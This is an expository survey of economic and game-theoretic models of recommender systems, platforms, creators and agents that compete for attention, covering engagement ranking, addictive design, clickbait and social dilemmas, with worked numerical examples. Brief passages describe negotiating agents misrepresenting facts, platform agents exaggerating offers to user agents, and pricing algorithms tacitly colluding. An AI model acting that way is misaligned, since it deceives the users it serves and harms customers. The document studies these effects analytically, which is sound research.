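# When competing recommender systems and negotiating agents turn aggressive: models, experiments and evidence from deployed systems

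## What these systems compete for and what counts as aggression

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video or the products at the top of a shop's page. A software agent is a program that acts towards a goal with some independence, for instance by collecting resources in a simulated world, setting prices or negotiating a contract. Both usually operate among rivals. A video app competes with other apps for the user's time, and a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargain over one price. Some of these systems end up excluding rivals, misleading people or wrecking deals that would have suited both sides, while others in similar positions do not. An aggressive strategy is a course of action that benefits the system using it by lowering the payoff of a rival, a counterpart or a user. The term describes this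 effect and does not imply that the software is hostile.

### How an engagement-trained recommender works

Recommenders exist because attention is scarce and something has to choose what people see. *Push and Pull* (2024), a paper on how platforms steer attention, opens with the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes the selection procedure that the large platforms broadly share.

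A fast filter cuts the available items to a few hundred candidates. A trained model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, mostly from how people with similar records engaged with similar items. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time and replies. The software sorts the candidates by these estimates, makes some adjustments (so that one author does not fill the feed, for example) and displays the top of the list. It then records the user's reactions, and engineers retrain the model with the new data included.

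The code that X has published for its "For You" feed follows this pattern. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to January 20, 2026. According to the documentation for the May release (X, 2026), a neural network estimates the probability that a user will take each of fifteen actions on every candidate post, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so the score accounts for displeasure only when users act on it.

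How a feed ranks posts depends a good deal on the weight it gives each kind of interaction. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. If one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare, and another has a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare, the 2018 weights give the first post a score of 0.40 and the second 0.30, counting a like as 1 and ignoring other interactions. With the 2020 reshare weight, the first post scores 0.115 and falls below the second, which still scores 0.30, although neither the posts nor the user has changed.

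Platforms rank by engagement because it gives them feedback on every item, which no measure of long-term satisfaction does. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 preferred completed views to thumbs-up ratings as training data because completed views were orders of magnitude more plentiful. But engagement is only a proxy for what the company and its users care about, and it can be a poor one. YouTube ranked by click-through rate until 2012, then changed to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails spread.

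### Why engagement and benefit come apart

A platform that ranks in this way treats what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this assumption can fail even for a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

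Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and takes the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. Items arrive one after another. Each has an average value v to the deliberate self for as long as that self still has an appetite for more, and each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After every item the appetite survives with probability q. Every item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user goes on to the next item without deliberating. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. A session therefore consists of a stretch that the user wanted, 1/(1 − q) items long on average, and an unwanted tail of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back:

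expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self foresees all this, and the user stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative.

The platform observes session length but not net benefit. With v = 2 and W = 1, content with q = 0.9 and no moreishness produces sessions averaging ten items and a net benefit of 10. Content with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6 produces sessions of the same average length but a net benefit of zero, so the platform cannot distinguish the two by average session length. The following results show the effect of raising moreishness step by step while q stays at 0.8.

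| Moreishness p | Expected session (items) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A team that tests each change and keeps whatever lengthens sessions will end up at the row with ten items. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that, when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. If moreishness rises slightly above that setting, the user gives up the service "cold turkey", even though every earlier change had looked like an improvement in the data.

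Engagement can still be a decent guide to user benefit. If moreishness is low throughout and items have roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge when content is not moreish but holds interest for longer and is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. To find out which case applies to a platform, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the changes that raise engagement also raise the satisfaction that users report in surveys.

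Measurements support the existence of a gap but don't settle its size. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults built for themselves with the feed that would maximise engagement. The engagement feed overlapped less with the participants' own feeds than with feeds drawn at random from the same items. Milli and colleagues found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them. However, what people say they want is not the same as what benefits them, and some evidence points the other way. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better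 off than a single bestseller ranking, though the gains were uneven. But a bestseller ranking is a weak baseline, and behaviour may track preference better where every choice costs money than in a free feed.

### Three contests

Platforms compete for users' time only because that time is limited. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) points out that people with unlimited attention would join every platform they liked, so each platform could make its decisions independently of the others. The most attention a user can divide among services is called the user's attention capacity. Some of a platform's gains increase total attention or sales. The rest are business stealing, which takes attention or sales from a rival and adds nothing overall. In Ichihashi and Kim's *Addictive Platforms*, business stealing can push platforms to sacrifice quality for attention.

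Creators compete for places in a feed that the platform ranks by a metric it chooses. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models each creator as choosing how much to invest in quality and how much in gaming tricks such as clickbait. Both raise measured engagement, but the tricks annoy users and take less effort than quality, which users like. The platform recommends the item that scores highest on its metric among those the user would tolerate, and creators put in the effort whether or not anyone sees the result. On real platforms, views are distributed very unevenly. On TikTok, according to figures that Narayanan cites, an account's most viewed video has on average 64 times the views of its median video. The platform can change how creators behave by changing the metric.

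Agents compete with other agents over resources or deals, often with no audience in between. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents on Gathering, a game in which each agent collects apples and can use a beam to knock the other out temporarily. In a negotiation, agents compete over the surplus, the total gain that a deal creates. If a seller would accept as little as 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100, the surplus is 40. These limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Either party may be a user agent, software that searches, compares or bargains on a person's behalf.

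### Rewards, policies and equilibria

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each step. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the default setting of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value; at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%. Discounting matters for aggression because getting rid of a rival takes effort now and brings rewards later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, each from its own reward, so each agent's conditions keep changing as the others learn.

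Game theorists usually set learning aside and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The strategies may be random, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, where each creator draws its mix of quality and tricks from a probability distribution. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone, and players may never reach one. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* models rival platforms and finds that the process can cycle without settling.

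### Greed and fear in social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which temptation or fear pushes each player into a choice that leaves all of them worse off than cooperation. In the simplest version two players each cooperate or defect. Both receive R, the reward, if both cooperate, and both receive P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues use these conditions:

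- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the victim of a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Their standard examples differ only in the last condition.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Equilibria without randomising |
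|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | one defects, the other gives way |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A player gets more by defecting in either case, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

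In Chicken, greed is still a reason to defect, but fear is not. A player gains by exploiting a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to yield. Haggling can take this form. Suppose two soft bargainers split the surplus of 40 equally, at 20 each, while a hard bargainer facing a soft one gets 28 and leaves the other 8, with 4 lost to delay. Two hard bargainers reach no deal and get nothing. T is then 28, R is 20, S is 8 and P is 0, the same ordering as in Chicken.

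In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, because defecting against one yields 3 and cooperating yields 4. A player defects only out of worry that the other will, so a credible assurance would be enough to keep both cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same assurance would only make defection more rewarding.

All of this presupposes a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A social dilemma of this symmetric kind cannot arise there, because two cooperators share the same fixed total as two defectors, so R equals P and the first inequality fails. Every good move in a zero-sum game hurts the opponent, so calling one aggressive adds nothing. Two platforms that divide a fixed number of a user's hours play a zero-sum game for those hours, but their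 contest can still reduce the benefit the user gets from them.

### Four measures of aggression

The simplest measure of aggression counts attempts to remove a rival. Leibo and colleagues count how often an agent fires its beam, relative to the time both agents are in play. A hit itself earns no reward, so the only benefit of firing is getting the apples the rival would otherwise take. Among companies, the closest equivalent is exclusion, such as cutting a competitor off from customers, but measuring it requires distinguishing exclusion from offering a better product.

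A system that sacrifices quality to capture attention mainly harms its users. Rising engagement and a rival's shrinking audience aren't enough to show that this has happened, because a real improvement would produce both. Researchers also need a separate measure of how much users benefit. In a formal model, this is the user's utility function. In field studies, it is usually a survey or a feed that people have arranged for themselves.

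Misrepresentation means gaining an advantage through a false or misleading statement about a product, the facts of a case or one's own reservation value. To measure it, researchers must know both the truth and what information the speaker had, which is far easier in an experiment with fixed facts than in a live market. Random errors, such as a language model getting a product's weight wrong, do not count, but errors that consistently favour the sale may. Clickbait falls partly under misrepresentation and partly under the capture of attention.

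Hard bargaining means holding out for a larger share of the surplus at the risk of impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal although one would have benefited both sides. Researchers can look at opening demands, concessions, the share of the surplus won and the rate of failed talks. They need to count failed talks because completed deals alone make hard bargaining look more profitable than it is. If half of all opponents in the haggling example are hard, hard and soft bargainers both earn 14 per negotiation on average, but a hard bargainer earns 28 per completed deal and a soft one earns 14.

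A finding on one of these measures is weak evidence about another. Besides Gathering, Leibo and colleagues trained agents on Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together than alone. When simplified to a two-by-two table, both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the harder skill is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Since the same payoffs and learning method can produce opposite results, a study of beam shots is a poor guide to how often a negotiating agent will lie.

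These behaviours also have different checks on them. A hard bargainer loses the deal as soon as talks reach an impasse. A feed that keeps users wanting more loses nothing until they quit, and an agent that makes a false claim may face no penalty unless someone discovers it. Low rivalry between systems can also harm other people. Two pricing algorithms that never undercut each other would score low on any measure of rivalry, but if they keep prices above the competitive level, they are colluding and their customers pay more.

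## Models of platforms competing for attention

*Addictive Platforms*, a 2023 paper in *Management Science* by the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, models competition between platforms for users' attention. In the model, competition sometimes protects users and sometimes leaves them worse off, depending mainly on how scarce their attention is. Competition should give platforms a reason to treat users well, because users who are treated badly are more likely to leave when they have somewhere else to go.

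### Joining a platform and spending time on it

Several platforms offer free services to one user, who represents the public. Each platform first chooses its addictiveness, d ≥ 0. Higher addictiveness lowers the value of joining a service but increases the user's urge to spend more time on it. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides attention among them, up to a capacity A. A platform's payoff is the attention it receives, a proxy for advertising revenue.

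The user's payoff is

the sum of u(a, d) over the platforms joined − C(total attention)

where a is the attention given to one platform and C is the cost of the time, such as lost wages or other pleasures. For any fixed amount of time, a higher d makes u smaller, but it makes the next unit of time more valuable. So the user would rather join the less addictive platforms and, after joining, spends more time on the more addictive ones. Joining an addictive platform and then ignoring it is worse than never joining, because signing up takes effort and gives away data.

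Ichihashi and Kim offer two explanations for this assumption. In one, early use creates a habit, and the user later needs more time on the service to get the same satisfaction. A far-sighted self decides whether to join, and short-sighted selves decide how long to stay, much like the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. In the other, which does not involve addiction in the usual sense, a platform that demands more personal data discourages people from joining but can personalise its service better, so time spent there is worth more.

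### Business stealing against the threat of leaving

Ichihashi and Kim use u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a−d)) and an attention cost of 0.5a in their figures, and both functions are simple enough to work through by hand.

With one platform, the user keeps spending attention until the value of another unit, e^(−(a−d)), falls to 0.5, the utility the user gives up for each unit. The user therefore stops at a = d + ln 2, or about d + 0.693. If the user's capacity is below 0.693, the user spends all of it on the platform even at d = 0, so a monopolist gains nothing by making the service more addictive.

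A second platform changes this even though total attention stays the same. A user with tight capacity divides it so that the last unit is worth the same on both platforms, which gives

a₁ = A/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

If both platforms start with addictiveness d = 0 and one raises its d to 0.02, it takes 0.01 of attention from the other through business stealing. The rival has the same incentive, so d = 0 cannot be an equilibrium for two platforms.

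What stops the escalation is the user's option to drop a platform and spend the saved time on the other one. Each platform can therefore raise d only until the user no longer cares whether to keep it. Ichihashi and Kim prove that, with K platforms and K at least 2, there is exactly one equilibrium without randomising. All platforms choose the same positive d, and it satisfies

best payoff from K platforms = best payoff from K − 1 platforms

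If the left side were larger, a platform could raise d a little, keep the user and gain attention. If the right side were larger, the user would leave at least one platform. A monopolist is less constrained, because the user's only alternative is to use no platform, which is worth zero.

### The example at two levels of capacity

Take A = 0.6. A monopolist sets d = 0, and the user's payoff is 1 − e^(−0.6) − 0.3 = 0.151. With two platforms, the user spends the full 0.6 whether on both or on one, so the time cost of 0.3 appears on both sides of the condition and cancels:

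2(1 − e^(d−0.3)) = 1 − e^(d−0.6)

Collecting terms gives e^d × (2e^(−0.3) − e^(−0.6)) = 1. The bracket is 0.933, so e^d = 1.072 and d is about 0.070. With two services to choose from, the user's payoff is then 0.112, roughly a quarter less than under monopoly.

At A = 1.0 the monopolist behaves differently. A user facing d = 0 would stop at 0.693, so there is unused attention to capture. To capture all of it the platform sets d = 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The user gets a utility of 0.5 at a time cost of 0.5, which leaves a payoff of exactly zero, the same place where the engagement-maximising platform of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves its users. With two rivals, a user who kept only one platform would spend d + 0.693 on it and leave the rest of the capacity unused. The condition becomes

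2(1 − e^(d−0.5)) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5(d + 0.693)

and its solution is d ≈ 0.163, with a payoff of 0.072. Here the second platform helps.

The switch comes at A = 2 ln 1.5, about 0.81, where one platform and two rivals choose the same d of about 0.118. The user's payoffs with one platform and with two also cross at this capacity, because rivals leave the user indifferent between using both platforms and using one. The payoff from two platforms therefore equals what a single platform with the same d would give, and the user gains from the second platform only if its arrival lowers d.

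The general theorem covers fewer cases than the example. It shows that competition does harm when capacity is so tight that a user would exhaust it on a single platform with d = 0, and that competition does no harm, and may help, when capacity is ample. Between these two cases, the result depends on the functions chosen.

### More platforms, or the same ones under one owner

Going from one platform to two changes both the level of competition and the variety of services. To separate these effects, Ichihashi and Kim also compare rival platforms with a single owner that runs the same services, offers them as a bundle and maximises their joint profit. This owner gains nothing by moving attention from one of its services to another. The last column below shows this benchmark for the example.

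| Capacity A | One platform: d, payoff | Two rivals: d, payoff | Two services, one owner: d, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0, 0.151 | 0.070, 0.112 | 0, 0.218 |
| 0.81 | 0.12, 0.095 | 0.12, 0.095 | 0, 0.261 |
| 1.0 | 0.307, 0 | 0.163, 0.072 | 0, 0.287 |
| 2.0 | 0.307, 0 | 0.307, 0 | 0.307, 0 |

By this standard, rivalry leaves the user worse off even at A = 1.0, where two rivals are better for the user than one platform. In the example, the user never does better with rivals than with the common owner. This result depends partly on the linear time cost. If each additional hour is more burdensome than the last, the user does better with rivals once capacity is ample, because the common owner then pushes the user's payoff to zero and rivals cannot.

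Adding platforms is also less harmful than the step from one to two suggests. The published figure stops at two, but the indifference condition works for any number. With three platforms and A = 0.6, d falls to 0.026 and the user's payoff rises to 0.180, above the 0.151 under monopoly. Each of the three platforms adds little to what the others provide, so the user would drop one over a small loss of quality. The payoff is still below the 0.244 that three services under one owner would give. This fits the general result that, for any capacity, once there are enough platforms, rivalry makes the services worse than joint ownership would. The proof assumes that the first moments on a platform are extremely valuable. The model therefore gives little reason to want fewer services, but more reason to think that rivals, left to themselves, will make a given set of services more addictive than they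 need be.

### When addictive features cost money

The model so far assumes that platforms can raise d without using any resources. Two platforms that divide a fixed 0.6 of attention get 0.3 each whether both choose d = 0 or both choose d = 0.070, so only the user is worse off at the higher level. In practice, making a service more absorbing takes engineers and experiments, so competing this way hurts the platforms too.

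Suppose d costs a platform 5d². An extra unit of d still wins half a unit of attention from the rival, so each platform raises d until the marginal cost, 10d, reaches 0.5. Both end at d = 0.05, where each has spent 0.0125 and holds the same 0.3 of attention as before. If both were bound to d = 0, each would save 0.0125, and the user's payoff would rise from 0.142 to 0.218. Neither will cut d to 0 alone, because it would lose attention to the other. The platforms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose outcome also harms the user.

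Ichihashi and Kim prove a broader version of this result. When the cost of addictiveness is above some threshold, rivals choose a higher d than a common owner would, and the user is worse off, however large the user's capacity. This cost, rather than the fear of losing the user, then limits d, so competition no longer helps to lower it, but each platform still raises d to take attention from its rivals. Platforms would therefore earn more if they agreed to cap d. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that they could do this by, for example, letting users hide the number of likes or stop infinite scrolling.

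### Usage limits, prices and taxes

A regulator who cannot observe d might limit the time people spend. Several governments have tried similar limits for online games. Thailand barred young people from playing at night in 2003, and China's "fatigue" system of 2007 made games stop giving rewards after a certain number of hours. In the model, such a limit lowers A. In the example with a monopoly, lowering A from 1.0 to 0.693 removes any reason for the platform to raise d and increases the user's payoff from zero to 0.153.

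With rivals a limit on total time works less well, because it leaves business stealing in place. Ichihashi and Kim show that no such limit brings d to zero. A limit on each platform can, since a platform gains nothing from extra pull once the user has reached the limit there. The difference is large in the example with two rivals and A = 1.0:

| Arrangement | Addictiveness d | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
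| Free services, no limit | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Best possible limit on total time (0.54) | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| Limit of 0.5 on each platform | 0 | 0.287 |
| Subscription price instead of attention revenue | 0 | 0.020 |

People cannot get these gains by setting limits for themselves. One user among millions has no influence on how a platform designs its service, so in the model every user chooses to keep the maximum freedom.

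In the last row, platforms earn their revenue from subscriptions. They gain nothing from extra minutes, so each chooses d = 0 and offers the best service it can. Each then charges a price equal to what it adds to the user's payoff, which is 0.134 here, and the user ends up with less than when the services were free and addictive. The reason is again the user's alternative. Someone who drops an addictive platform can spend the saved time on another addictive platform, where an extra hour is worth a lot, so platforms have to leave the user with a larger payoff. Ichihashi and Kim prove this ordering for the case in which spending time, up to capacity, does not itself reduce the user's payoff; the example shows that the ordering can also hold when it does. I would be careful about applying this result to real subscriptions, since it assumes a user who foresees the whole effect of d before joining.

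*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes another possibility, a tax on capturing attention, on the ground that platforms sell more attention than is good for society. It concedes that the amount and scope of the tax would be hard to set. In the model above, the tax's effect depends on what it costs a platform to raise d. If raising d is free, taxing a fixed share of attention revenue changes nothing, because a platform that keeps 70% of its revenue still wants as much attention as it can get. With the cost of 5d², a 30% tax would lower d from 0.05 to 0.035.

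### What the harmful result depends on

The comparison at A = 0.6 depends on Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that the monopolist chooses d = 0 when a higher d would earn it no more. The user spends 0.6 at d = 0 and would also spend 0.6 at d = 0.243, where the user's payoff is zero, so the monopolist earns the same either way. If it chose the higher value, two rivals would be better for the user even with very scarce attention. Ichihashi and Kim reply that any cost of raising d, however small, would lead the monopolist to choose zero. That seems a fair reply, though it means that the argument depends on the version of the model in which raising d is costly. That version also holds up when the hard ceiling on attention is replaced by a cost that rises steeply beyond A.

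This result depends on users being able to join several platforms at once. If a user could join only one of two or more, each platform would try to offer the best deal at the point of joining, and all would choose d = 0. The more easily people move their time from one app to another, the closer the market is to the business-stealing case. Field experiments can test how easily they do this.

The effect of competition also depends on the type of feature. Addictiveness is harmful by definition in this model, but some features, such as better search or a faster feed, make a service both more absorbing and more worth joining. Investing in these features both attracts users and holds their attention, and Ichihashi and Kim show that rivals then offer higher quality than a common owner at any level of capacity.

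Two limits are harder to fix within the model. First, its quantities have no units. Nobody has shown which design features correspond to d or how many hours a capacity of 0.81 represents, so a regulator cannot use the model to determine which side of the threshold the users of today's apps fall on. Second, the model assumes a single user who understands exactly what each platform will do to them, whereas many real users do not.

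### Users who do not foresee the harm

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) extends Ichihashi and Kim's model by adding naive users and a dominant platform. An incumbent and an entrant each choose h, the share of their content that is harmful but engaging. Users spend more time on the platform they join as its h rises. Unlike rational users, naive users ignore the harm when they choose a platform. If both platforms choose the same h, both types of user prefer the incumbent. In the basic model each user joins only one platform, an assumption that removed all addictiveness in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

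The incumbent must choose between limiting h to keep its rational users and giving them up to exploit the naive ones. An example with invented numbers shows how competition changes that choice. Suppose the true benefit of joining is 0.6 − h at the incumbent and 0.4 − h at the entrant, each user's time is 1 + h, and naive users always prefer the incumbent.

| Share of rational users | Incumbent alone | Incumbent facing an entrant | Effect on users |
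|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | h = 1; naive users get −0.4, rational users stay away | h = 1; naive users get −0.4, rational users get 0 at the entrant | none |
| 30% | h = 0.6; everyone gets 0 | usually h = 1; naive users average about −0.33, rational users get at most 0.2 | worse |
| 50% | h = 0.6; everyone gets 0 | h = 0.2; everyone gets 0.4 | better |

In the middle row, an incumbent without a competitor earns 1.6 by setting h = 0.6, which keeps all users, and 1.4 by setting h = 1, which keeps only the naive ones, so it chooses h = 0.6. When it faces the entrant, the incumbent can be sure of keeping the rational users only at h = 0.2, which would earn it 1.2. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies. With a probability of about 6/7, the incumbent gives up the rational users and sets h = 1, the maximum level of harmful content.

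Banchio and colleagues prove that, with all else held fixed, users as a whole are always better off in an equilibrium where all of them stay with the incumbent than in any equilibrium where some leave. When rational users go to a healthier rival, the incumbent loses its reason to restrain itself, and the rival can also raise h because its users no longer have a decent alternative. Data portability rules, which make it easier for an entrant to match the incumbent, cannot help users while few of them are rational, because the entrant keeps the gain. Informing users makes both platforms less harmful once enough people understand the harm, but if the incumbent's advantage is large, it also gives the incumbent the entire market.

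This work confirms that competition can harm users but explains the harm differently. It arises because some users cannot see what they are choosing and competition makes the others more expensive to keep, not because attention is scarce. The paper reports that the main results also hold if users can join both platforms. The assumption I find most doubtful is that naive and rational users spend the same time on a given platform in the basic model. People who recognise the harm might also cut down, though an extension of the model relaxes this assumption.

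### Platforms that learn from their users

Platforms also compete by learning what to recommend, and a platform with more users learns faster. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models this competition without addictiveness. Two platforms want as many users as possible, and users want good recommendations. Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm, a procedure that repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and balances trying new ones against using the best found so far. Each user then picks one platform and stays with it permanently.

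When two platforms compete for a single user, the user gets the best result available, as in textbook models of competition. If one platform doesn't offer the best algorithm for that user, the other can win the user by offering it.

With N users the outcome is much less certain, and an algorithm's value to each user depends on how many people supply it with data. For example, the best algorithm might be worth 5 to a user who is alone on a platform and 9 when everyone is there. A platform with a mediocre algorithm worth 6 with everyone's data can then keep the whole market, because any one person who left for a rival with the best algorithm would get only 5. The users would all be better off if they moved together, but none gains by moving alone. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that every level of quality between the best algorithm's value with one user and its value with all users (5 and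 9 here) can occur in some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium falls below the lower value. A platform that enters first and attracts all the users can end up offering the lowest quality in this range.

Making platforms share their data removes this advantage but creates another problem. The user who receives an unproven recommendation bears the risk, while all users benefit from what the platforms learn. Each user would therefore rather let others try it, so a platform that experiments as much as would be best for users as a whole loses them to one that experiments less. In an example with one safe and one risky option, and users who value later rewards as much as immediate ones, Jagadeesan and colleagues find only one possible quality level when both platforms choose the same algorithm. That level falls between the worst and best outcomes with separate data.

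The range of possible outcomes widens as users become more patient, which the model represents with a higher discount factor. Users who care only about the first recommendation get the best possible result, because other people's data arrive too late to affect it. In this model, a powerful platform neglects its users, which is a milder fault than working to hook them. The models of addictiveness have no counterpart to the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee also assumes that platforms care only about the number of users. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a platform with advertising income might settle on a worse equilibrium within the range.

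*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about a newer market, in which developers build generative models, platforms choose which ones to offer, and users choose a platform. Adding platforms or models does not necessarily raise users' welfare or the diversity of what is on offer. When users simply go to the platform they like best, there may be no equilibrium unless the platforms randomise. Giving each person a user agent that compares all the platforms is not a complete solution, because the platforms' agents can exaggerate what they offer, as Zheng, Hong and colleagues show in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026).

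## Models of creators competing inside an engagement-ranked feed

Platforms compete for users' time, but creators supply most of the content that fills it. Ranking that content in a feed makes creators compete with one another, because one post can rise only if another falls. The ranking rule also determines what they compete on, since they put their effort into whatever raises their score. Users gain from this competition if only quality raises the score, but they may not if creators can also raise it in ways that take less effort.

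### Quality, tricks and a tolerant user

Immorlica and colleagues study this second case, with a platform that shows each user the highest-scoring post the user would accept. In the paper's main example a view is worth 1 to the creator and, for a post with quality x and y units of tricks such as clickbait,

user's benefit = x − y/t + a

engagement = x + y

creator's cost = x + c·y

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, a is the benefit of a post made with no effort, and c, which is at least 0 and below 1, is the cost of a unit of tricks. Benefit is relative to the user's best alternative, so the user rejects any post whose benefit would be negative. In the example, which is based on Twitter, offensive wording attracts retweets with an angry comment and careful work attracts plain retweets, but Twitter's score counted both alike. The same results hold if the tricks are interpreted as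 the moreishness in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

With two creators, t = 1, a = 1 and c = 0, tricks are free, so both creators use them up to the limit the user accepts, which is 1 + x for a post of quality x. Engagement is then 1 + 2x, so the post with the higher quality wins. No fixed quality can be an equilibrium, because a rival could win by offering slightly more. Creators therefore randomise. If F(x) is a creator's chance of beating its rival with quality x, its expected payoff is F(x) − x, which must be the same for every quality that creators use. That gives F(x) = x, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better of the two posts has an average quality of 2/3. The user's benefit is x − (1 + x) + 1 = 0, whichever post wins.

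The table compares this outcome with ranking by quality alone and with picking at random among acceptable posts. It also includes engagement ranking when tricks cost 0.5 per unit. All figures are averages for the post shown.

| Ranking rule | Cost of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
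| Quality | either | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random recommendation leaves the user better off than engagement ranking, even though creators make no effort when posts are recommended at random. An effortless post is still worth 1 to the user, and creators have no reason to make it worse. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation does better whenever all users are alike and a is positive. If a is zero or negative, both rules give users zero utility.

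In the version with moreish videos and two types of user, engagement ranking does better than random recommendation in some cases where the types are fairly similar, and worse in some cases where they are far apart.

### Why good posts also carry clickbait

In Immorlica and colleagues' model, clickbait tricks and quality rise together, because a creator can add only as many tricks as the user will tolerate, and users tolerate more in better content. They prove that when users are alike and tricks cost something, a post with more tricks has at least as much quality in any equilibrium. With several types of user, the pattern holds among the posts aimed at each type but not necessarily across all posts.

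They test this on survey data that Milli and colleagues collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They measure a tweet's tricks by the anger readers saw in it, and its quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation between the two is 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, and it is close to zero for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. This is weak support, and likes are themselves a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the same correlation would appear without any extra quality.

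### Costlier tricks can mean worse posts

In the table, raising the cost of tricks from 0 to 0.5 cuts the quality of the post shown from 0.67 to 0.14. In both cases, competition leads creators to spend the full value of a view. They spend all of it on quality when tricks are free, but much of it on tricks when tricks cost money. At a cost of 0.5, half of all posts have zero quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, if users are alike and a is above −1, the quality users consume always falls as c rises, and that engagement ranking matches quality ranking on this measure only when c = 0.

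A creator who doesn't know the ranking metric has to spend effort finding out how to game it. Publishing the metric makes gaming easier and, surprisingly, could raise quality. X has published its code, so by this argument its users may see better posts. They could still be worse off, because the gain in quality comes with even more clickbait. In the example, the user's payoff is 0.08 when gaming takes effort and zero when it takes none. The case for publishing therefore depends on valuing quality for its own sake, or on reasons outside the model such as public scrutiny.

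### When engagement ranking fails to maximise engagement

Ranking a fixed set of posts by engagement produces the most engagement possible, but this may not hold once creators respond to the ranking. If users are alike, engagement ranking still yields at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Immorlica and colleagues show that it can yield less when users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks. Their proof assumes two creators, tricks that take no effort and many user types, though their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough.

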